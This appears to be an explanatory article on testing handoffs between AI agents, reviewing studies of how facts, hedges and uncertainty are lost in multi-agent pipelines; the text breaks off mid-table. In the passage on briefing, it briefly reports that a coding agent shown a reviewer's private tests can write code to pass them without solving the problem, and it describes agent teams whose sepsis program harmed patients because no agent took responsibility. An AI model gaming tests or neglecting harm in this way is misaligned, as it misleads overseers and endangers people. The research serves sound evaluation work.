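# Testing whether source context and uncertainty survive handoffs between AI agents

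## What is a handoff between AI agents, and what does testing one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out one part of a task. It has a role, instructions and often tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. Developers increasingly put several agents on the same job. For example, one reads the documents, another analyses what the first one found, and a third writes up the result. Agents that work in sequence, each building on earlier output, form a pipeline. The orchestrator is the program or agent that decides which agent runs next and what input that agent gets.

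A handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes the material that another agent, or a person, works from. The first agent passes on an artifact, such as a summary, a plan or a set of filled-in fields. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that artifacts let the next agent carry on without going back through everything upstream. But if the artifact leaves something out, the next agent may have no way of knowing that it was ever there.

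Some vendors use "handoff" more narrowly. In OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff happens only when control moves to a specialist agent, which is then responsible for replying to the user. If a manager agent calls a specialist but stays in charge, OpenAI uses the term "agents as tools". Information can go missing either way, so the wider sense is more useful for testing. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) also treats a sub-agent's report and one agent's takeover of another's unfinished work as the same kind of event.

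The definition of "agent" is also disputed. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) reserve the term for systems that choose their own next step, and call a predefined chain of model calls an "LLM workflow". They add that workflows show similar failures, including error cascades, so the distinction matters little for handoffs.

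### Fixed sequences and orchestrators

The simplest arrangement is a fixed sequence, in which each agent performs one task and passes its output to the next. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026) describes this linear pipeline as the most common and standard type.

*MarkovSim* (2026), a system that runs computational simulations for engineers, is a clear example of a handoff. Its first phase turns the engineer's request into a problem specification, made up of a text description and the figures and data files it refers to. A planning agent uses the specification to write a simulation plan, with a folder for each stage and step. The engineer approves both documents. An execution agent then works from the plan alone, without receiving the specification, and no agent passes on its reasoning messages. The designers did this to keep each agent's input short while retaining what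 the next one needs. As a result, a condition in the specification reaches the execution agent only if the planning agent wrote it into the plan.

In the other common arrangement, an orchestrator delegates work to other agents. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent that plans how to answer a user's question and creates sub-agents to research different parts of the question in parallel. The sub-agents condense what they find, and the lead agent combines the results.

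The channel between the two is narrow in both directions. According to the developer documentation that Anthropic publishes for its agent software, an ordinary sub-agent starts with none of the parent's conversation, and the only content the parent passes down is a single prompt. Going back up, only the sub-agent's final message returns. The sub-agent may have read dozens of files; the parent gets the summary, and may summarise it again in its own answer. (The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that copies the whole conversation so far.)

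Anthropic's early experience shows how a handoff from a lead agent to its sub-agents can go wrong. The lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". Each sub-agent interpreted its instructions reasonably, but one looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Real systems mix the two arrangements. Anthropic's system ends with a fixed step in which a separate citation agent searches the source documents for passages that support each claim in the finished report. This step returns to the sources after several handoffs, which many pipelines never do.

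### What "validated" means

Teams usually check each agent's output before the next agent uses it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance. A grader can be a string match, a second language model with a scoring guide, or a human expert. A validated output is one that has passed the check set for the agent that produced it. That check may cover only some aspects of the output, so it may not have included a comparison with the original source.

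An example with an invented trial and invented agents shows how much the two can differ. In an interim report on a drug trial, 6 of 30 treated patients relapsed, compared with 9 of 30 untreated patients. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points worse on the drug to about 32 points better, so it includes zero. The trial excludes patients over 75. Three agents turn the report into a finding for a busy reader.

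The extraction agent fills in a form with fields for the drug, the outcome, the counts in each group, the interval and whether the report is interim or final. The form passes a check that every field has a value and that each value matches the report. But it has no field for who could take part, so it omits the exclusion of patients over 75.

The analysis agent works from the form. It calculates relapse rates of 20% and 30% and a relative reduction of (30 − 20) / 30, or one third, and copies the interval into its output. It redoes the arithmetic as a check, and the arithmetic is correct. The output no longer includes the word "interim", which wasn't used in any of the calculations.

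The writing agent has to produce one plain sentence, so it writes "the drug cuts relapse by a third". Its check correctly confirms that the figure matches the analysis and that a lay reader could follow the sentence, but the interval has now disappeared as well.

The arithmetic is right and "a third" traces back to the report, but the reader gets what looks like a settled finding about patients in general. The trial is unfinished, its data are compatible with no benefit or even some harm, and it offers no direct evidence about anyone over 75.

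The first check compared the output with the source but missed the loss because it looked only at what was on the form. Anthropic's guide distinguishes two kinds of check for research agents. A groundedness check tests whether the sources support the claims in the output, while a coverage check tests whether the output includes the key facts a good answer needs. The extraction agent's output received only a groundedness check. Even that check is less useful later in the chain, because if the writing agent's only source is the analysis agent's figures, its sentence passes as long as it matches them.

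A pass is also evidence about only one run, because language models vary from run to run. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding on three runs in a row. "Validated" can mean that an output passed this time or that the agent passes reliably, and pipelines seldom record which.

### Three levels of test

The easiest test to run covers one agent alone. The tester supplies an input and scores the output, often along with the steps the agent took, such as which tools it called. This works well for finding an agent that misreads tables or gets a calculation wrong. But because the tester supplies the input, the test can't show what an earlier agent would have left out. The writing agent in the trial example might do very well on a test analysis that mentions the interim status and the exclusion, even though the real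 analysis agent omits both.

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that agents were reliable on several individual stages but markedly worse when they had to run the whole pipeline. The agents had to build the pipelines as well as run them, so the drop can't be attributed specifically to handoffs between agents. It does show that scores on individual stages are a poor predictor of performance on the whole pipeline.

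A handoff test examines what information passes from one agent to another. *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), defines handoff accuracy as the share of handoffs in which the receiving agent has the correct task context, scope and constraints. It treats this separately from the accuracy of tool calls, since one agent can call another correctly and still brief it badly. In its travel-booking example, the test checks whether the hotel agent used the dates of the flight that the flight agent had just booked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) sets a similar standard, "handoff completeness", which means that all required context is transferred and nothing is silently dropped. It lists this separately from checking that a message has the right fields and data types, a check the trial form would pass every time.

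Such a test needs real output from the upstream agent. Software testers often replace a component with a mock, a stand-in that returns a prepared response, to make tests faster and repeatable. But *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that if every interacting component is a mock, the test gives no real insight into how the components fit together.

A handoff test helps identify which step caused a failure. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) audited 292 programs built by an orchestrator and its sub-agents. When a program broke one of two requirements, the auditors checked which agents had the necessary detail. If the orchestrator never obtained it, they recorded an elicitation gap. If the orchestrator had it but did not include it in any message to a sub-agent, they recorded a hand-off loss. If the sub-agent had it and still got it wrong, they recorded an implementation error.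 The program fails in the same way in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. The audit undercounts hand-off losses because it recorded an implementation error even when the sub-agent received the detail only after writing the code. It also covers only requirements precise enough to search for, and most loss of context is hard to measure, according to the paper.

As that concession suggests, the main limit of handoff tests is that someone has to decide beforehand what the next agent needs. Even if the artifact is complete, the next agent may ignore or misuse it, and the final answer may be wrong.

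An end-to-end test checks the final answer by running the whole system, from the user's request to the outcome. It is the only level of testing that measures what the user cares about. For agents that change things over many turns, Anthropic favours judging the end state, because agents can reach the same correct result by different routes and a test that accepts only one route will fail good work. The company also suggests intermediate checkpoints for complex workflows. End-to-end tests are hard to run well. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists a near-complete working environment and realistic inputs among the requirements, and notes that the familiar difficulties of deciding what the right output would be and coping with variation between runs get worse at this scale.

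Even a well-run end-to-end test can pass a faulty run. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) studied systems that retrieve documents and then generate an answer from them. Of 551 runs with a fault in some stage, 202 (37%) still gave a correct answer. When general-purpose coding agents looked for the faults in those 202 runs, Claude Code correctly named a faulty stage in 29% and Codex in 16%, compared with 71% for a method that examines each stage regardless of the final answer. A correct answer in one of these runs doesn't show that the next run will be correct, because the same fault may affect the answer there.

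A failed end-to-end test seldom shows where the fault is. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) deliberately degraded the evidence going into a multi-stage pipeline and sorted 240 groups of runs by outcome. Only 17 were preserved successes. An end-to-end score would combine the other 223 into one failure rate, but they included different engineering problems: 143 cascades that began with output the software could not parse, 71 cases where the pipeline detected the degraded evidence but failed to recover, and three where an audit gave false assurance.

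In the trial example, the pipeline passes an end-to-end test if the reference answer is only "relative reduction of one third". It fails if the reference answer also includes the interval, the interim status and the exclusion, but the tester still has to work out which of the three agents dropped each detail.

### What a handoff test checks

The first property is that source context survives, meaning the scope, conditions and exceptions that the original attached to a claim. The trial's age limit and interim status are both examples. Keeping the words may not be enough when the context is a requirement. Sun and colleagues found that a condition the next agent must satisfy can reach that agent as a caveat, which it acknowledges and then disregards.

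The second is that the artifact flags uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the source, like an interval that includes zero, and some arises inside the pipeline. Suppose the trial report were a poor scan, and the extraction agent's model rated "6" and "8" almost equally likely for the treated group. The form would still show a 6 with no sign of doubt. If the correct number were 8, the drug would cut relapse by a ninth instead of a third. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes the general point that an artifact can be separated from the uncertainty behind it, and lists a structured field whose value is in doubt as one case. Comparing the form with the report might catch a wrong digit, but it won't show that the model was unsure about a correct one.

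The third property is that the person who receives the pipeline's output understands it well enough to act on it. This can fail even when the first two hold. The final page could include the interval, the word "interim" and the age limit, and a hospital manager could still believe after reading it that the drug works for everyone. Comparing texts won't detect that misunderstanding, so the tester has to ask the reader what they conclude from the page.

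## Why can agents that pass their own tests fail when chained?

A solo test estimates how often an agent succeeds on inputs like the ones its tester chose. In a pipeline, the agent works from the previous agent's output, and if that output is poorer than the test inputs, the agent will probably succeed less often than it did in the test. For example, a 95% pass rate on complete analyses doesn't apply to the incomplete ones that reach the writing agent in the drug-trial pipeline.

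### Why multiplying pass rates gives the wrong answer

People usually estimate a pipeline's pass rate by multiplying the pass rates of its steps. If four agents each succeed 95% of the time and all four must succeed, the pipeline passes 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. With ten such agents, the rate is about 60%. This shows why long chains can fail often even when each agent is reliable, but it assumes that each agent passes as often in the pipeline as it does alone and that failures at different steps are independent.

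The exact formula makes neither assumption. If G₁ to G₄ stand for good outputs from the four agents, and the bar means "given", then

P(all four good) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ | G₁) × P(G₃ | G₁, G₂) × P(G₄ | G₁, G₂, G₃)

Solo tests correctly estimate how often later agents succeed on good outputs from earlier agents only if the test inputs resemble those outputs. An output can also pass its check without being good enough for the next agent. Suppose every output of the first agent passes, but 20% omit a detail that the second agent needs. If the second agent succeeds on 95% of complete inputs and 40% of incomplete ones, its success rate in the pipeline is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84%. Multiplying the two solo test results (100% and 95%) would give 95%.

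Correlated failures usually make a chain succeed more often than multiplying its agents' success rates would predict. A badly scanned document, for example, may cause every agent to fail. Suppose four agents each succeed on 95% of cases. The pipeline would succeed on 95% of cases if all four failed on the same 5%, and on 80% if their failures never overlapped. Multiplying the four rates gives about 81%, near the bottom of that range. If the pipeline succeeds only 60% of the time, at least one agent must be doing worse in the chain than in its own test, because the rate could not fall below 80% if each agent still succeeded 95% of the time.

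Correlated errors do harm when one agent is supposed to check another. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. A checking agent might catch 90% of the errors that a tester plants, yet catch far fewer of those its partner actually makes, because it tends to miss the same things its partner does.

Later agents can also repair earlier mistakes. If they fixed half the errors from the first three steps, the four-agent pipeline would succeed about 88% of the time (0.975³ × 0.95). But repair is hard to rely on. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise. When the initial majority was wrong, the group corrected it only about a third of the time.

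An agent can also handle the parts of a task and fail the whole when there is no handoff. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and found that competence at sub-tasks doesn't reliably add up to success on the whole task. In one early example, GPT-4 often satisfied individual constraints on a travel plan but satisfied all of them in only 0.6% of plans. Later systems with outside verifiers reached about 65%. A pipeline's failure therefore doesn't prove that the handoffs caused it, because a single agent might have failed at the same job.

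### What failure taxonomies can and can't show

Researchers can find out what goes wrong by reading the logs of failed runs and sorting the failures into types. The best-known result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It lists 14 failure modes derived from 150 traces, which are step-by-step logs of runs. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The full dataset covers seven software frameworks and more than 1,600 traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives the number as 1,642 and notes that a language model did the labelling.

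MAST puts the 14 modes into three groups:

- **System design:** for example, an agent disobeys its task or role, or has no clear stopping condition.
- **Inter-agent misalignment:** for example, an agent ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification:** checks are missing or wrong.

People often cite MAST for the claim that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination. That number appears to come from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists that version's shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%, and the first two add up to 78.7%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, attribute the 79% to the larger dataset. But *Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages changed in the latest revision, so it omits failure-mode frequencies.

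For the newer dataset, a trade-press article by Blair Hayes lists the three most common modes as repeated steps (15.7%), actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%) and failure to recognise when to stop (12.4%). None of these involves losing a fact at a handoff. In a breakdown by MAST mode in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), "information withholding" accounts for just 0.8%. Such losses may be rare, but they are also easier to miss in a log than repeated steps, because noticing an omission requires knowing what should have been there.

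The shares also depend on the systems studied. Cemri and colleagues used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep a private context. Some MAST failure modes, such as loss of a shared conversation history, can't occur in that setting. New ones also appear, such as one agent having a useful capability that the others never discover.

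The taxonomy from Pitre and colleagues focuses on communication. It draws on 3,211 failed debates about medicine, finance, code and other subjects, and has six broad categories containing 24 specific types. Of these debates, 94.9% included a failure to recover from or correct an error, and 83.4% included a failure in reaching consensus. Three annotators labelled a sample of 200 debates, and their label sets overlapped by an average of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for specific types. The percentages describe groups that argue over one answer, so they may not apply to pipelines, where an agent may never see the original question.

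Neither taxonomy can show what caused a failure, because many of the same errors occur in successful runs. An annotating model that didn't know the outcomes found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 successful debates. Reasoning errors were equally common in successes and failures, at 35%. Persistent wrong framing is a more plausible cause, since it occurred in 8% of successes and 60% of failures, but a hard question could produce both the wrong framing and the wrong answer. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the MAST label "incorrect verification" applied to 94% of one model's failed runs, but also to 50% of its successful runs.

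### Comparing one agent with a divided team

Dividing the same job in different ways gives better evidence about the causes of failure. *Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) did this with simulated bank compliance work. The agents dealt with customers, looked up records and had to follow ten policy rules. For example, they had to freeze the account and escalate the case if there was a possible match with a sanctions list.

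Li and Wang compared three arrangements with the same tools and the same policy text:

- A single agent handled the whole case.
- A pipeline split it into intake, research and decision, and each stage saw only the previous stage's summary.
- An orchestrator delegated work to sub-agents with limited tools and saw only their written reports.

They ran 100 task variants, generated from five basic scenarios, with each of two models: Qwen2.5-32B, a small open-weight model, and gpt-4.1-mini. The main comparison came to 596 runs. The scoring software looked for facts that should have changed the decision, such as a hidden owner of a company. If an agent discovered the fact but the expected wording was missing from any handoff on the way to the decision, the fact counted as lost. These are the results for facts that had to cross two handoffs in the divided arrangements:

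| Arrangement | Facts lost, Qwen2.5-32B | Facts lost, gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and sub-agents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The single agent's zeros are true by definition, since it has no handoff at which to lose anything. The differences for Qwen are still large. The orchestrator arrangement found the most facts (26) but delivered only four intact to the decision, compared with seven for the pipeline and 16 for the single agent. With gpt-4.1-mini, the stronger model, the pipeline delivered 29, slightly more than the single agent's 27, so dividing the work into a pipeline did almost no harm on this measure.

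Losing a fact could cause a missed risk or a needless escalation. In one scenario, Qwen's sub-agents found a hidden owner in ten runs but lost the fact in eight, so the bank failed to screen that person. In another, the customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person (someone whose public position calls for extra checks), but the date of birth and nationality showed that it was someone else. That fact was lost in 14 of 16 runs, leading to needless escalation. A test for missed risks alone would not have detected this second mistake.

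The study provides much less evidence about compliance itself. Only 8 of the 596 runs (1.3%) completed the task with the correct escalation decision and no critical violation. Nearly every run failed, including those by a single agent, so the results can't show how many would have complied if the facts had survived. The counts behind the percentages are also small, and many runs are variants of the same few scenarios, so the gap between Qwen's two divided arrangements could be chance. Li and Wang also gave the single agent either the full policy or a tool for looking it up and found no systematic difference, but that comparison used only the five basic scenarios.

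According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, Ao and colleagues showed in 2026 that if two arrangements give their agents different information, a difference in results can't be credited to coordination. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov therefore kept the model, tools and prompt template the same across five ways of coordinating forecasts on 100 prediction markets. No difference between any two of the five remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect of coordination alone may be small, or 100 questions may be too few to detect it. Someone testing handoffs, though, wants to measure the effect of changing what the deciding agent knows, and Li and Wang's design measures it directly.

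### What orchestrators leave out

Information can also be lost when an orchestrator briefs a sub-agent. The *AppSci-Bench* audit of agent-built programs found hand-off losses in 29 of 292 programs (9.9%). In all 29, the lost information was the name of the field that holds an attached file, which the program needs to read the document. Among the 126 programs that had to handle attachments, the loss rate was 23%.

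In one case the orchestrator told the sub-agent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three field names, all wrong, so its program never received the contract it was supposed to review, and it scored 0.37. In another attempt, the sub-agent received a hint about the file data, and its program scored 0.50.

The losses varied with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 attempts each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight of 18. Of the 29 losses, 24 came from the contract compliance review, the only attachment task whose specification had no section on the interface. When the researchers ran three of the models in their makers' coding tools, where the same agent could read the specification and write the code, none of the programs failed to read attachments. Sending the specification to the sub-agent as a file would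 remove this handoff problem.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested briefing more broadly, giving 33 commercial models 110 scenarios, each with a list of roles and a shuffled set of facts and instructions. The model had to decide which items each role needed and, in a separate task, write the prompts for the roles. It passed a scenario only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%.

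When models assigned items to roles, they often left out the background that several roles shared. Depending on the arrangement, 12% to 39% of the roles that did the work and 17% to 45% of the roles that reviewed it lacked this background. A reviewer without the background may approve work that contradicts it.

Giving every agent all the information can also cause failures. A coding agent that sees the private tests meant for its reviewer can write code to pass those tests instead of solving the problem. In the assignment task, models sent an average of about 2.2 items per scenario to roles that shouldn't have received them (reported as a leakage rate of 217.9%, where 100% means one leak per scenario). *PerspectiveGap* scored only the briefings and never ran the sub-agents, so it can't show how many of these mistakes would have spoiled the work, and some of the extra information would have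 been harmless.

### When nobody is responsible for the whole

A team of agents can fail even when its members know the goals. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents knew both goals, but no program could meet both on this data, so they had to choose a balance between them.

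In some runs one agent built the program, and in others a manager agent divided it into eight parts for eight coding agents. All the agents in a run used the same Claude model, and there were usually about 30 runs for each model and arrangement. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The drop was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Missing more cases also saved money, so the teams had settled on a different balance between detection and cost, and their code wasn't necessarily worse.

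On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a good solo result nor a good team result on another task predicts how the same model will behave in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams ran the assembled program on real data less often than single agents did, were less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after statistical adjustment for those three behaviours, which therefore account for an estimated 84% of the gap. The estimate has two weaknesses. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's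 outcome, and on the recommender task the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Experiments that changed the team provide firmer evidence. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document that was shared with everyone, and a coding agent served as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. This brought every model back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task, and all but Opus 4.6 to within a few points of that range on the recommender task. The document alone didn't make agents more likely to test the assembled program or find its faults, which suggests that supplying the information wasn't enough. Group chat and mutual review, even review focused on safety, didn't reliably close the gap with single agents. The experiments used only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

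### When teams do better, and what a coordinator can catch

Some jobs do benefit from being split among agents. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations across six benchmarks, using the same tools and prompts and matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, teams with a central orchestrator solved 63% of tasks, while single agents solved 35%. The work split naturally, with separate agents covering news, company filings and operations.

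On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did about as well as single agents (a difference of −0.3%). Using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of tasks. Newer models will exceed that level on more tasks, though the study's strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the leaders.

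Kim and colleagues also report that agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central orchestrator. These figures measure the extra computation caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the logs, so they don't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often. When the researchers compared task failures directly, the ratios were only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%. The amplification figure didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination.

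Simple probability also rules out the alarming reading. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a bound for agents that work in parallel on separate parts of a task. If each errs as often as a single agent working alone would, a team of *n* can fail at most *n* times as often as that single agent. The teams in the study had no more than four agents, so under those conditions they could fail at most four times as often.

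In the same model, if four agents each have a 5% chance of error and any error spoils the result, the team fails 18.5% of the time. A coordinator that catches and corrects three-quarters of the errors would reduce the failure rate to 4.9%, about the same as for one agent. In Kim and colleagues' results, teams with a central orchestrator beat independent teams on five of the six benchmarks, but used nearly four times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as a single agent. The independent teams were easy to beat because the final step joined their outputs without comparing them. None of the team designs was a fixed pipeline.

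Two contradictory reports give an orchestrator a reason to investigate, but a report that omits a fact may look complete. That may be why an orchestrator could help in Kim and colleagues' experiments. In Li and Wang's experiments, by contrast, Qwen's sub-agents left most of the decisive facts they found out of their reports to the orchestrator.

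## Do claims keep their meaning and their sources as they pass between agents?

A claim passed from one agent to another may lose its hedge or gain an invented detail, with nothing to show the receiving agent which parts came from the source.

### The telephone game

Researchers first studied this with a version of the telephone game, in which each player whispers a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass a text along chains of 50 steps. Every model in a chain received the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, continue it or write something inspired by it. The researchers tracked broad properties such as length, toxicity and reading difficulty. These properties were often significantly different after many steps than after one, and they drifted more when the instruction left more freedom. Comparing models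 after a single step could also give the wrong ranking. When the task was to write something inspired by the text, Mistral-7B's output was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first step, but Llama3-8B's was much less toxic after nine.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well facts survive repeated translation. Small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) translated English documents into other languages and back 100 times. One news item began by reporting that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. A check that looked only for the number 50,000 would pass all these versions. Facts survived much better through French than through Thai. Stricter instructions reduced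 the errors, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated the experiment 100 times. Of 26 details in the article, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, which matter most in practice because few pipelines have anything like 100 handoffs. Names and places central to the story lasted best, while hedges, quotations and supporting figures disappeared early. Asking the last model to write for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost details. The instruction at each step was to share "the important parts", so the models were supposed to leave things out, but they had to decide what was important and rarely kept the hedges.

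### How "may" becomes "does"

A model can also drop a hedge when it is supposed to keep everything. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports or rewrite them for a different audience. One report described a chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, but the paraphrase described it as the cause.

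To measure such changes, the researchers had another model, gpt-5.4-mini, compare each original with its rewrite and judge which expressed more certainty. They didn't tell it which text was the original, and they ran every comparison twice with the order swapped. People agree only weakly on these judgements (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the model's judgements matched the average human rating better than a typical individual rater's did.

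Between 12.5% and 75.3% of rewrites changed the certainty of the original, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. In the scientific text, nearly all the change happened in the first rewrite. In the medical text, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, so a test of a single handoff would have found only half the rate seen after five.

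Telling the models to preserve certainty, keep the meaning and add nothing unsupported cut the share of distorted scientific paraphrases only from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, so a tester who looked only at average certainty would see no problem even though four in ten paraphrases were still distorted.

Using a larger model didn't reliably help either. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences it paraphrased, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Haiku. Low temperature had protected facts in the translation chains, but always choosing the most likely next word, the least random setting, made certainty distortion worse.

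Most of these results concern isolated sentences. When the models rewrote whole radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences changed in certainty, though the researchers haven't validated that measurement against human judgements. For academic abstracts the rate was 15% to 25%, and certainty rose at least three times as often as it fell.

### Comparing claims in both directions

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a claim changes less when a record of its source is passed along with it. They used only claims labeled "not enough info" in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, meaning that the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts them. The published percentages fit a set of 500 claims. Each claim passed through five agents, and each agent had to write a "concise verified summary"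 for the next one. No agent received new evidence, so none could verify the claims.

Cao and Dou ran the agents on five small open-weight models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They built one same-model chain for each model, in which that model did all five steps. In the mixed chain, the order was always Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Granite. Every claim went through each chain three times.

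Every chain had two versions. In the text-only version, an agent received the previous agent's text and returned plain text. In the other, it received a structured record and had to return one. The record held the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence for it and the history of its handoffs.

Cao and Dou used entailment to find out how a claim had changed. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A small classifier estimated the probability that one text entails or contradicts another. It compared each agent's output with the original claim instead of the previous version, which matters because small changes that look harmless one at a time can add up.

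The contradiction test comes first. If the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.65 that the output contradicts the original, the claim is "contradicted". Otherwise the class depends on whether the probability of entailment reaches 0.30 in each direction:

| Class | Output entails original? | Original entails output? |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Yes | Yes |
| Expanded | Yes | No |
| Contracted | No | Yes |
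| Drifted or lost | No | No |

The fifth agent might turn "the drug may reduce relapse" into "the drug reduces relapse". This output entails the original, because if the drug does reduce relapse, then it may. The original doesn't entail the output, because a drug that may reduce relapse might turn out not to. The rules therefore class the lost hedge as "expanded", together with outputs that keep the claim and add an invented detail. Cao and Dou don't report such a case, but this classification follows from their definitions. To count lost hedges, a tester would have to read the expanded outputs or compare certainty separately, as Belem and colleagues did.

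The loss of an age limit can be classed as expansion or contraction, depending on how the source states the limit, although the reader loses the same information either way. If an agent changes "the drug reduces relapse in patients aged 75 or under" to "the drug reduces relapse in all patients", it has expanded the claim, because the new version entails the original. But if the limit was in its own sentence, such as "the trial excluded patients over 75", and the agent deletes that sentence, the output is contracted.

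These derivations assume that the classifier judges entailment correctly. Cao and Dou chose the thresholds that best matched 145 human-reviewed labels, and 0.30 is lenient. If the classifier gave a 35% chance that "may reduce" entails "reduces", the pair would count as equivalent and the results wouldn't show the lost hedge. Entailment also can't show whether an agent follows a requirement, since the agent may repeat it word for word and then ignore it.

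### Measuring added detail, drift and provenance

The second measure, unsupported detail accretion, is the share of an output that has no support in the original claim or the available evidence:

accretion = unsupported factual units ÷ all factual units in the output

Software splits the output into units at sentence breaks, semicolons, line breaks and joined clauses. A unit is supported if the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.50 that the original or the evidence entails it. "The film was released in 2002 and won three awards" has two units. If the original gave only the release date and the evidence didn't mention awards, accretion is one half because one of the two units is unsupported.

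When the agent turns "may reduce" into "The drug reduces relapse", the accretion score is 1, the maximum, because the new sentence is a single unit that goes further than "may reduce". It gets this score even though the agent dropped a hedge and added no detail.

Semantic drift is a cruder measure. A model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. A drift of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Cao and Dou are right to treat drift as a supporting measure. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, similarity to the original fell only moderately while two-thirds of the details disappeared. Removing one "may" will probably shift an embedding even less.

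The last measure, the provenance preservation rate, applies only to chains with records. It is the share of outputs at a given stage that pass all five of these checks:

- The output is valid JSON (a standard format for structured data) and its claim field isn't empty.
- The support status matches the one the agent received.
- The source is the same.
- The evidence is intact.
- The handoff history and the count of handoffs are right for that stage.

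### What the records changed

These are the percentages of outputs that were still equivalent to the original claim after each agent:

| Chain | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
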